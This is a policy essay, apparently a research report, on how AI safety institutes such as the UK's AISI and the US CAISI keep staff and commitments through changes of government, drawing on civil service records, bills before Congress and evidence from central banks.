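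Schools in the same places but outside the municipality's control showed no such effect, so a local cause such as a recession is an unlikely explanation. The loss of experienced staff is harder to separate from a new mayor's other changes to the schools, such as new policies. Outgoing governments may also cause some of the disruption. Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff before they leave.

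The US federal government has protected most of its career staff from this sort of replacement, and they have mostly stayed. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) studied the records of 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and staff of the defence departments. About 7.7 per cent of senior career executives left in an ordinary year, compared with 9.3 per cent in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra departures from a group of 7,000. Professionals in the grades just below were slightly less likely than usual to leave in that first year, perhaps because their bosses' departures created chances of promotion.

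Politics had more effect on departures from agencies whose mission clashed with the president's views, such as a liberal agency under a Republican. Bolton and colleagues estimated that about 20 per cent of senior executives would leave within three years if no new president took office and their agency shared the president's views and was high on his agenda. If a new president took office and the agency was at odds with his views and low on his agenda, about 26 per cent would leave and roughly three-quarters would stay.

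For an institute, this suggests that most of the people who run its tests would stay after an ordinary change of government, while its senior managers would be somewhat more likely to leave. But Bolton and colleagues counted departures and did not examine what the remaining employees worked on, so their results are better evidence of whether technical capacity survives than of whether commitments do. Their data also end long before the dismissals at NIST in 2025. Since then the senior career service has shrunk to its smallest size in at least 25 years, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*.

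Governments can get experts without offering protected careers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how an expert named Uhler came to run the US Steamboat Inspection Service at a time when politicians were filling the Post Office with their supporters. They assumed that someone who understood steamboats should inspect them. One appointment doesn't prove much, but a government that cares about a technical job may fill it well without a rule requiring it to.

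### Staff who resist and staff whom ministers ignore

A permanent staff can also preserve commitments that people voted to end. Sherk, in *Tales From the Swamp*, argues that protection from dismissal shields career officials from accountability for how they use federal power, and he wants Congress to make all federal employees removable at will. Gailmard and Patty's model strengthens this objection, because in it the experts who stay are the ones with strong views. A permanent staff at an AI safety institute would probably include many people who worry about AI more than the average voter does.

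One defense of permanent staff is that they do not make policy. When the Trump administration was planning dismissals at NIST, Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, answered the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up AI progress by saying that NIST carries out policies set by others and does not choose the country's priorities. That is a fair description of much technical work, but testers also decide what score counts as dangerous and which model to examine first, and people with different views about AI could reasonably make different choices.

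I think the objection is right about open decisions. If a new government announces that the institute will stop testing for some danger, staff who keep testing for it are defying the government. The case for permanent staff is stronger when nobody has decided to drop a commitment. A new minister may never have heard of it, or may let it lapse because other work seems more urgent. Staff who remember it can put it back on the agenda and make the minister either keep it or openly drop it.

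Staff can also be too weak. The minister in charge of the Model Testing Office ended publication without dismissing anyone, so career protection would not have prevented this. On Gailmard and Patty's account, ending publication could eventually damage the office's technical capacity too, because the people who cared most about the abandoned work would have little reason to stay and their replacements would have little reason to learn how to do it.

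Staff in that position would need some authority of their own, such as a right to publish their methods and results or a duty to report dropped tests to a legislative committee. Otherwise the minister can keep them on and use their skills for something else.

Long careers can also leave an organisation with too narrow a range of experience. The panel that reviewed the Reserve Bank of Australia described its senior executives as "relatively homogeneous in terms of experience and knowledge", according to iTnews' *RBA lacks C-level tech skills, review finds*. By the time of the review, about 30 per cent of the bank's staff worked in information technology, up from about 20 per cent in 2012, and the panel wanted more technological expertise among senior executives. An AI safety institute that promoted mainly from within could face the same problem much sooner, because the systems it tests change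 faster than a central bank's work.

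## The case for short contracts and staff from AI companies

People who prefer short contracts argue first that the work changes quickly. When the British institute began its research on control, no AI developer had defences against a misbehaving model, so the institute's researchers simulated some and attacked those. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both running monitors that check what their models have done. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the institute and became its chief scientist, describes the change in *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website. His own job changed almost as much in about two years. At first, roughly 80 per cent of his technical advising was on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent about 80 per cent of it moving between most of the institute's research teams.

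Permanent staff can retrain, and Irving himself kept up, but people who have built advanced models also know things that the institute cannot find out by asking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how developers train their top models. A recruit who has trained such a model knows roughly which tasks developers train it on and which tools help it perform best.

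Inside knowledge of AI companies goes out of date. Someone who left a company in 2024 knows how it trained models in 2024, and she still owes her old employer confidentiality. An institute that hires people for their inside knowledge therefore needs to keep hiring new people.

The British government also had few such people to begin with. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments had to develop their own technical expertise. In August 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, replied to a freedom of information request. DSIT's *Response* (2024) said that the institute had made some short-term appointments to get skills the civil service lacked.

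### What a long career would cost a researcher

Most offers from AISI, the British institute, fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. At the top level, the base salary is only £71,525, and a "technical allowance" of £73,475 makes up the rest. The employer's 28.97 per cent pension contribution applies only to the base.

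The institute's top salary, about $195,000, is high for the civil service but low for the field. The Star reported that many of the institute's staff had given up packages worth millions of dollars, and that some called the job a government "tour of duty". Suppose a researcher could earn $2 million a year at an AI company. Two years at the institute would cost her about $3.6 million, and ten years about $18 million. Some people who will give up the smaller amount would never consider giving up the larger one, and a policy of hiring only for long careers would lose them.

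The same gap gives staff a reason to leave before their contracts end. In a 2026 advertisement for someone to lead its work on pay, AISI described pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The institute's leaders evidently don't regard every departure as healthy rotation. Supporters of short contracts can accept this, since losing a researcher after six months is much worse than losing her at the planned end of a two-year contract.

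### Hiring without open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires British government departments to appoint civil servants on merit after an open competition. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces the rule. Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, or when the government is taking part in certain employment schemes. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments (Exception 1) and secondments (Exception 3).

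The institute approached the regulator in 2024 because ordinary hiring was too slow. The people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, argued in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the name-blind applications and standardised panels used in ordinary hiring can also make niche technical talent harder to spot.

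The two organisations piloted a "class approval". Normally, a department needs the regulator's approval for each exceptional appointment at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, typically director level, or at any grade with a salary that high. Under a class approval, the regulator agrees in advance to a set number of appointments, with limits on the type of role and how the department recruits for it. The institute then chose its own recruits after several technical and behavioural interviews and reported the appointments to the regulator. The regulator was satisfied enough to raise the number and offer the method to other organisations. In the year to March 2025, the Civil Service Commission (2025) issued ten class approvals across government.

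The legal route doesn't quite fit the argument for rotation. The institute based its case partly on rare skills, but the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) explains that a temporary appointment under Exception 1 requires only an urgent or short-term need. The review also says that departments should ideally fill such posts through full competition as soon as possible. The rules therefore treat these contracts as a stopgap, while supporters of rotation want to use short contracts indefinitely. They could do so without exceptions by holding open competitions for two-year posts, but hiring would be somewhat slower.

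### What the published records show

The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, publishes the class approval appointments twice a year. Its file for April to September 2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, includes 15 people at the institute, all on temporary appointments of 24 months.

| Date the regulator was notified | Posts | Number | 24 months later |
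|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Head of testing; head of alignment; research engineer | 3 | April 2027 |
| May 2025 | Technical engagement lead | 1 | May 2027 |
| July 2025 | Societal resilience data scientist; software engineer; research lead; software engineering lead | 4 | July 2027 |
| September 2025 | Software engineering manager | 1 | September 2027 |
| October 2025 | Lead research engineer; research engineer; chief information security officer; technical programme manager; software engineer; senior research scientist | 6 | October 2027 |

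The file includes the October group even though its title ends at September. Its dates show when the regulator heard about the appointments, and people may start work later. Irving, for example, joined in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024.

If the contracts did begin on those dates, all of them had at least eight months left when Andy Burnham's government moved the institute in July 2026. They would end between April and October 2027, well before the next general election, which is due by August 2029. If each were followed by a second 24-month term, eight of the 15 second terms would end in the months before the August deadline and the other seven within about ten weeks after it. A government elected that summer could inherit a newly arrived head of alignment and a chief information security officer who was about to leave.

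AISI says it has "over 100" technical staff, so these 15 people are at most about 15 per cent of them. They are about 6 per cent of the whole organisation, which had around 250 staff according to AISI's 2026 job advertisement, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*.

The true share of staff on short contracts could be much higher, because the files cover only Pay Band 2 and above. Research engineers in the files are probably there because of their salary, not their rank. Below that level, departments can make exceptional appointments themselves, usually for up to two years, and the Civil Service Commission does not list them individually. DSIT made 16 exceptional appointments in July and August 2024, 15 of them below the senior civil service. The department said that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff at the institute. The Commission has also published a file for October 2025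 to March 2026, so the count of 15 from the other files is a minimum even for the best-paid recruits.

### Secondees and former employees

Many people believe that AI safety institutes rely on secondees from the leading AI companies. Unlike former employees, who have resigned but may hope to go back, secondees keep their jobs at the company, may still be paid by it, and expect to return.

British records suggest that the institute hires former employees of AI companies rather than borrowing current ones. None of the 15 institute appointments in the regulator's file is a secondment, while all 18 others are, including 12 lawyers on loan to the competition regulator. The UK government's *Response*, an official list of DSIT's exceptional appointments in the summer of 2024, shows the same pattern in more junior posts. It marks an AI policy manager as a secondee, but not the institute's technical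 staff at the same grade.

Some of the institute's leaders also came from AI companies. Jade Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI, according to AISI. Irving led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute, as he explained in *Why I joined AISI*. An exception is Adam Beaumont, who served as the institute's director and had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

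Some secondees may still work at the institute. The regulator publishes individually approved secondments in separate monthly lists, and a 2024 advertisement, DSIT's *UX Engineer*, offered secondment as one way to take the job. A secondee could come from a university or charity rather than an AI company. The file also doesn't give previous employers, so it doesn't show how many of the 15 came from AI companies.

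Former employees of AI companies are a more durable source of staff than employees on loan. A company that lends staff could call them back during a dispute, and the institute would lose them just when it needed to test that company. Rivals would also have good reason to refuse access to their unreleased models if the person examining them was going to return to a competitor.

### When a contract runs out

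An employee may be able to stay when her contract ends. The institute can ask for an extension, she can enter an open competition, or the department can make her permanent through a process that the regulator has approved as fair. The regulator rarely refuses extensions. In the year to March 2025 it fully approved 41 of 49 requests to extend appointments at Pay Band 2 or the equivalent salary, partly approved six and refused two, according to the Civil Service Commission.

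A minister who wants to end a research programme staffed on short contracts can let the contracts expire and not replace the people. She doesn't have to dismiss or reassign anybody, and outsiders may notice only that the papers have stopped. If the same team had permanent posts, she would have to give its members other work, and they could ask why.

The institute also loses experience when contracts are short. If it spread two-year contracts evenly and never renewed them, half of the staff would leave each year and the average employee would have been there for one year. Nobody employed at one election would still be there at another four years later. The actual end dates are clustered, with 11 of the 15 contracts in the table due to end between July and October 2027.

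New recruits may also have little reason to learn what only the institute can teach them. In the previous section's example, a tester who is certain to leave after two years doesn't learn the institute's methods because she would gain too little from doing so. She will bring current skills from industry, but she may never learn which of a developer's earlier assurances turned out to be wrong.

Some of this loss is avoidable. The regulator's 2024 review recommended that departments plan for succession whenever they make an exceptional appointment. The institute could also stagger contract end dates and have each recruit overlap with a successor for a few months. Irving said he would stay on as an adviser after leaving to found a non-profit research organisation, so his successor will be able to consult him.

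### Conflicts of interest

A recruit from an AI company may own shares in a company whose models she will test, and a tester who plans to work for an AI company may not want to embarrass it. The British government has rules for both problems.

The best-documented case of the first kind involves an investor rather than a former employee. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, held stakes in Anthropic and several other AI companies when he took charge of the taskforce that became the institute. Under an agreement described in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, which were all within the taskforce's scope. He sold them at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise. He gave up any personal gain from a fourth holding, in Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions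 involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with outside interests.

The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover fixed-term staff as well as permanent officials. They apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves, and normally for one year after more junior staff leave. Most leavers need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, including if they had official dealings with the new employer in the past two years or saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Somebody who had tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic would need permission to join either. The department can then impose a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or limits on the person's work, for up to two years after they leave.

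The conditions on officials who leave for AI companies can be light. James Lowe, the UK government's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told him not to use privileged information but required no waiting period. It set stricter conditions for Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, who joined Anthropic 18 days after leaving in February 2025. She had to avoid contact with the government for three months, and for a year she could not lobby it for Anthropic's particular benefit. The records don't show that either of them worked at the institute. None of the four leavers that DSIT (2026) listed for January to March 2026 went to a leading AI developer.

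Such lists cover only the senior civil service and its equivalents. A research engineer who earns as much as a director without holding the rank could leave for a company whose models she had tested, and the public might never learn what conditions applied to her move.

Recusal, which means staying out of decisions that involve a personal interest, also has limits. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of the government's research funding agency ARIA, took a senior job at Anthropic and planned to keep his public post. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from matters involving the company (Figueiredo, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, 2026). The chair of the Commons science committee was not reassured, and her letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether the government considered any conflict too serious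 for recusal to solve.

Recusal has another drawback at a testing institute, because a former OpenAI engineer who stays away from OpenAI's models cannot use much of the inside knowledge that made her worth hiring. The institute could let her design the tests and have a colleague with no connection to the company run them and write the report, but only if it had enough such colleagues. An industry background does not provide political protection either, as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, found at CAISI.

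### How careers shaped central bankers' decisions

Selling shares removes a financial interest but doesn't change what somebody learned to believe in her last job or hopes to do in her next one. The political scientist Christopher Adolph studied both influences in his 2013 book *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* by comparing the careers of central bankers in dozens of countries with the policies they chose. Those who came from private finance tended to prefer lower inflation than those who had built their careers in government bureaucracies, even when the law gave them the same independence.

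Adolph's two explanations are that people absorb the views of their past employers and that they try to impress the employers they hope to work for later. These call for different safeguards, because a waiting period makes it harder to trade a favour for a job but doesn't change a sincere belief that a former employer's models are safe.

He also found that governments used these differences to influence policy. A government could respect its central bank's legal independence and still choose people whose careers suggested they would agree with it. This weakens the case for short contracts, because a government that renews or replaces staff every two years gets many more chances to choose. During one Bank of England governor's eight-year term, the British institute could fill the same post four times.

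An AI tester's career incentives are harder to predict than a central banker's. Most banks and bondholders dislike inflation, so central bankers who want jobs in finance have a fairly clear idea of what will please their future employers. AI companies compete with one another, so a tester who wanted to join one might go easy on its models and be strict with its rivals'. But if she wanted a job on a company's safety team, a record of finding serious flaws might be her best qualification.

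Good job prospects outside government can also make a tester braver. If a minister tells her to soften a report, she can resign and probably earn more within weeks. A career official with a mortgage and hopes of promotion has more to lose. But the tester may be much less willing to refuse if the request comes from a company that she expects to hire her.

An institute can offer different contracts for different jobs. Up-to-date skills matter most for the people who devise attacks on the newest models, and they could join for two or three years. The people who record what the institute has promised, manage its access to models and remember how each developer behaved could have permanent posts. The British institute already employs experienced civil servants alongside researchers who would otherwise work at AI companies, so it could build on its current staff. However, the permanent staff would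 need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test. Otherwise they could record that the institute had tested every model without noticing that new researchers were running easier tests than their predecessors.

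## The case that law and money matter more than personnel

The fourth view is that people stay at a public body that has a legal basis, a secure budget and a sponsor in government, and gradually leave one that doesn't. If departures result from lacking these things, rules on fixed terms, permanent posts and short contracts would add little at an institute that had all three, and could not make up for having none of them.

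Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has made the legal part of this argument in Congress. MeriTalk reported that he told a hearing it was unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency, and that the government needed something with a "long-term mission". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law, but he wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, while Obernolte called its model evaluations essential.

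### Why people might leave a weak institute

In July 2026 CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but nobody in the government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to them. CAISI had apparently done some testing a few days before the Trump administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but the results seem to have had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

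A researcher who takes a large pay cut to work for the government presumably wants her work to have an effect. In the earlier example based on Gailmard and Patty's model, a tester who was certain to keep her job gained 12 from learning the institute's methods and needed at least 10 to make learning them worthwhile. If her influence were worth half as much to her, she would gain only 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 and wouldn't learn them.

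The British institute offers a rough comparison with CAISI. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, or a little under twice as much money per person. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Since the British institute has no statute either, this comparison supports the case for money and a sponsor more than the case for law. But the institute still describes pay and retention as a top priority in its job advertisements, so money hasn't solved its staffing problems.

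Some departures don't fit the theory. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. A statute and a larger budget would not have kept him in the job, but a rule against dismissal without cause might have. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. He may have left because the office had so little influence, but people resign for many reasons.

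### Who controls the money

The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's figure for 2026 was about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, so about a third of the institute's money that year was borrowed. The two sources are fairly consistent and imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

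The Federal Reserve pays its staff from its own income, which includes interest on bonds. An AI safety institute has no bonds, but it could charge fees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the institute's director charge fees to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to the private auditors that the institute would license. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without waiting for Congress to approve a budget.

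Of the US proposals, this one comes closest to giving the institute its own income, as a central bank has. But the director would set the fees, and the commerce secretary would choose the director. A secretary who wanted a smaller institute could appoint someone willing to charge very little. The independence of the income would therefore depend partly on how independent the director is, so tenure would still matter.

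The same draft authorizes $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. Even authorization has been hard to get. Transformer reported that lawmakers wanted to put something closer to $100 million into a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), but a House rule limited them to $20 million.

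Both bills would let the commerce secretary pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, about $290,000. That is well above the British institute's top salary of about $195,000 but far below what the leading companies pay. The narrower bill allows only 15 such experts. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year, or 44 per cent of the US institute's present $10 million budget and 22 per cent of a $20 million one. The institute could not afford to hire many people at that salary, which limits how much the high pay ceiling would help.

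### Staffing rules in the US bills

For most of the institute's existence, Congress has been considering a law to formally establish it. The Senate's commerce committee approved such a bill in 2024, according to SIIA, a software industry association, but it did not become law. The institute therefore had no statutory basis when Trump returned to office.

Members of Congress have since proposed several more bills. The table compares the bills' rules on people and money. "Silent" means the bill has no rule on dismissing the head.

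| Bill | Appointment | Term | Removal | Hiring outside normal rules | Money | Expiry | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | No separate head; NIST's director sets up the center | None | Silent | Up to 30 experts across NIST, until the end of 2035 | None in the center's section | None for the center | Sent to a Senate committee in February |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce secretary | None | Silent | Experts, with no limit on numbers | $100m a year for 2027–29, plus fees | 3 years | Discussion draft |
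| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce secretary | None | Silent | Up to 15 experts | $20m a year for 2027–32 | 5 years | House committee took it up in June |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce secretary | None | Silent | None | No authorization; narrow fees | — | Sent to House committees in July; since revised |
| Secure AI Development Act | Five officials choose board members; commerce secretary adds outside experts | Up to 3 years, renewable once; chair up to 2 years | Required in two cases; otherwise silent | None for the board | None for the board | None for the board | Proposed in July |
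| Revised FRONTIER Act | — | — | — | — | — | — | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | — | — | — | — | — | — | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | — | — | — | — | — | — | Discussion draft |

The dashes mark points not covered by the commentaries on those bills discussed below. None of the bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

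Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the commerce secretary must choose a director with suitable experience but may dismiss her at any time. On the 1992 index of central bank laws, the act would score 0 for the director's term, her appointment and rules on holding other offices. Read literally, the index would give the act the full score of 1 for dismissal because it has no provision on the subject. That would be misleading, because American courts normally let whoever appoints an official remove her if the law doesn't address dismissal. A score of 0 makes more sense, so the act would leave the director as exposed as she is now.

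The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* instructs the head of NIST to set up a center but doesn't create a director position. It raises the number of experts that NIST can hire outside the usual rules from 15 to 30. Anyone who works for an agency under the bill without being a federal employee, such as someone on loan from an AI company who stays on its payroll, would have to certify that they will not perform core government functions. Inspectors general would check every year who was paying these workers. The Senate bill calls them "temporary fellows", and the Great American AI Act also contains a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows.

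The two House bills also encourage the institute to use temporary staff. Both require an annual report to Congress on gaps in the institute's workforce, with recommendations for filling them through fellowships and rotations, including from outside government. Neither bill calls for a plan to build a career staff.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is the only one in the table that sets terms of office. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to decide which model capabilities pose a serious risk. After the first appointments, the board would largely choose its own members by voting on replacements. This would give it some distance from ministers. Appointment by a body's own board earns the top score on the 1992 index.

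The bill protects board members less than it appears to. Their three-year terms are shorter than a president's, and a member who wants a second term needs the support of those who vote on it. The bill requires the board to remove a member who breaks its conflict-of-interest rules, but doesn't prevent dismissal for other reasons. Members also lose their seats if the commerce secretary decides that they should not see classified information. The secretary is supposed to decide this within 60 days of a member's first appointment, but the bill doesn't limit the reasons for the decision.

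### Power without an office

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) to turn one part of the Great American AI Act into a bill (for background, see Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would have put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing auditors, writing regulations and receiving developers' safety reports. The Under Secretary would also have advised on emergency orders to suspend a model.

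The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that a single line in the bill's definitions created the Under Secretary's position. The bill authorized no budget and gave the Under Secretary no special power to hire, yet most of the regulations were due within 180 days. The commerce secretary would have made the appointment alone, although the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The criticism is persuasive because legal authority is of little use for the first few years if the official who holds it has no staff.

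*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that go further: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before each release of an advanced model, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on private organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, so it would need many more skilled public staff than the institute has now.

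These powers would address the complaint that nobody has to listen to the institute. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, they could also make it harder for Congress to give the institute's head a secure term.

### What a statute would preserve

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's order with one signature, whereas repealing a law takes a vote in both houses of Congress. A statute therefore helps protect an organisation from abolition, but doesn't guarantee its survival. The US Agency for International Development had its own statutory basis from 1998, but the Trump administration still dismantled it in 2025 and moved what remained into the State Department.

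The House bills also expire. If Congress passed both on 1 July 2027, the section of the Great American AI Act on the institute would lapse on 1 July 2030, and its equivalent in the AI Security and Innovation Act on 1 July 2032. The president who takes office in January 2029 would still be serving on both dates, and could end the institute's legal basis by vetoing a renewal. The institute might carry on without a statute, as it does today, but it would lose the protection the bills had given it.

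American central banking also began under temporary charters. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States for 20 years each. It let the first charter expire in 1811, and the second expired in 1836 after President Jackson vetoed a renewal. The Federal Reserve started with a 20-year charter too, which Congress made permanent in 1927.

The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the plan in November. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues noted that most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, those measures would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office, and the new administration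 would inherit rules that nobody was yet used to following.

A statute's requirements matter as much as its duration. The AI Security and Innovation Act makes the director responsible for evaluating American and foreign models, but it lets her decide which models qualify and lets developers refuse access. She "may" publish an evaluation if she thinks it appropriate. A revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), adds that publications should go through NIST's usual internal review where the director considers this practicable. That might improve the reports, but it wouldn't require her to release any.

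A law like this would still have let the minister in charge of the invented Model Testing Office do everything she did, if the director had agreed with her or feared losing the job. A protected term would make a difference because the bill gives the decision on publication to the director personally. Without one, the minister can replace a director who wants to publish.

A statute can protect promises to developers more directly than a director's tenure can. Under both House bills, no federal, state or local government could use what a company shares with the institute to regulate that company's related activities. The Future of AI Innovation Act would let only the company and the center access the company's confidential material. A tenured director could make the same promises, but she couldn't bind other agencies. But the House bills also forbid the institute to make a company's information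 public without its consent, so a developer could hold up a report that relied heavily on material it had supplied.

Warner's bill is the best example of a law doing what no personnel rule could. It would require developers to give the government access to each frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), at least 21 days before release. Violations would carry a minimum fine of $100,000 a day. Early access would no longer depend on who ran the institute or on that person's relationship with the companies.

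But the National Security Agency would get the access, not the US institute. Pre-release testing might outlast several governments even if the body that first promised it lost its purpose. That would be a success for anyone who cares mainly about the commitment, provided the new testers were as capable and as willing to report what they found.

### The case for staying close to the White House

Some people would rather an AI safety institute have a powerful sponsor than legal protection. In 2026, officials at the US institute began reporting informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, as ABC News reported.

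The people who influenced the decision in the dispute over Mythos and Fable had the president's ear, and a statute might not have changed the outcome if it left CAISI several levels down in the Commerce Department. Britain's institute has benefited from similar connections. Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister on AI, and Transformer found that the institute appeared to have more influence across government than CAISI did.

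The two House bills try to guarantee some of this access by law. The director would have a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. A president who didn't want the director's advice could still ignore it or decide the matter in a smaller meeting.

Relying on a sponsor is most dangerous when the government changes, because the sponsor leaves. A new president may see an institute that worked closely with the last one as part of the old administration, and without a statute or its own income, the institute would have little protection. Supporters can answer that an institute could use its influence now to gain things that are awkward to abandon later, such as a larger staff, expensive computers and other agencies that depend on its test results. That would be a reasonable bet if the money came, but in November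 2026, after the White House had drawn the officials closer, the allocation was still $10 million a year.

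## Whether fixed terms hold when a government wants the governor out

Central banks have statutes and income that AI safety institutes lack, so fixed terms are more likely to work at central banks. If a government can still remove a central bank governor whenever it likes, a fixed term is unlikely to give an institute's director much protection.

### Counting governors

The simplest evidence is the governor turnover rate, the number of changes divided by the number of years. Turkey's central bank changed governor twice between 2009 and 2018, in 2011 and 2016, so its rate was 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 a year, or one change every five years, which matched the legal term at the time. Between 2019 and 2024 it changed governor five times, a rate of 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 a year, or one change about every 14 months.

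Cukierman and colleagues used the turnover rate of central bank governors in 1992 because their index of central bank laws worked badly outside rich countries. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, apparently because governments there often ignored the law. Economists call this the gap between legal and actual independence. High turnover did go with high inflation in developing countries. If the law gives governors five years and they last 14 months on average, they probably can't refuse the government much.

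A low rate is harder to interpret. A governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades.

In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2007) used data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. They found that a governor's chance of being replaced in a given year rose with the share of the term already passed, political and regime instability, elections, and inflation.

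High inflation can lead a government to replace its central bank governor. Suppose the price of imported oil doubles, inflation jumps, and an angry government replaces a governor who had been perfectly independent. Turnover and inflation then rise together, even though the governor's lack of independence didn't cause the inflation. When Dreher and colleagues allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, the turnover rate no longer had a statistically significant link with inflation across countries, and they concluded that it is a poor measure of independence. A governor who loses her job over high inflation may be facing the kind of accountability that supporters of fixed terms accept.

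Their finding that governors were more likely to leave office when there was an election is more worrying for fixed terms, which are supposed to separate the governor's job from the political calendar.

Surveys of central banks suggest that early departures are common. Central Banking's *Governors at four in five central banks left before their term ended* reports on a 2021 survey of 30 banks. Over the previous 20 years, 24 of them had lost at least one governor early. They had lost 46 governors this way, eight of them at a single bank. A year later, Central Banking's *Median bank has had four governors in past 20 years* reported that median for a group of 28 banks. Four governors means three changes, or a turnover rate of only 0.15 a year. The two surveys may have covered different banks, but together they suggest that a bank can have an unremarkable turnover rate and still have lost a governor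 early.

These are small samples of banks that chose to answer, and one more bank with eight early departures would have changed the total a lot. Governors also leave early because they are ill or get a better job offer, so testing whether fixed terms hold requires knowing why each governor left.

### Separating political exits from ordinary ones

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) tried to find out whether fixed terms hold when a government wants the governor out. Their International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, covers 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024.

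They first set aside changes of governor that followed clear rules, if the press had reported no government displeasure with the old governor and no political favour towards the new one. All three economists then read the news coverage of the rest. They classed changes caused by a personal scandal as routine and those caused by short-term political considerations as political.

This method catches cases that a count of early exits would miss. For two decades, governors in India had received a two-year extension after their first three years. Raghuram Rajan left in 2016 without one, after weeks of public attacks on him. Nobody cut his term short, but Bolhuis and colleagues use his departure as an example of a political one. If the law had given him a single five-year term, his opponents would have had to remove him openly.

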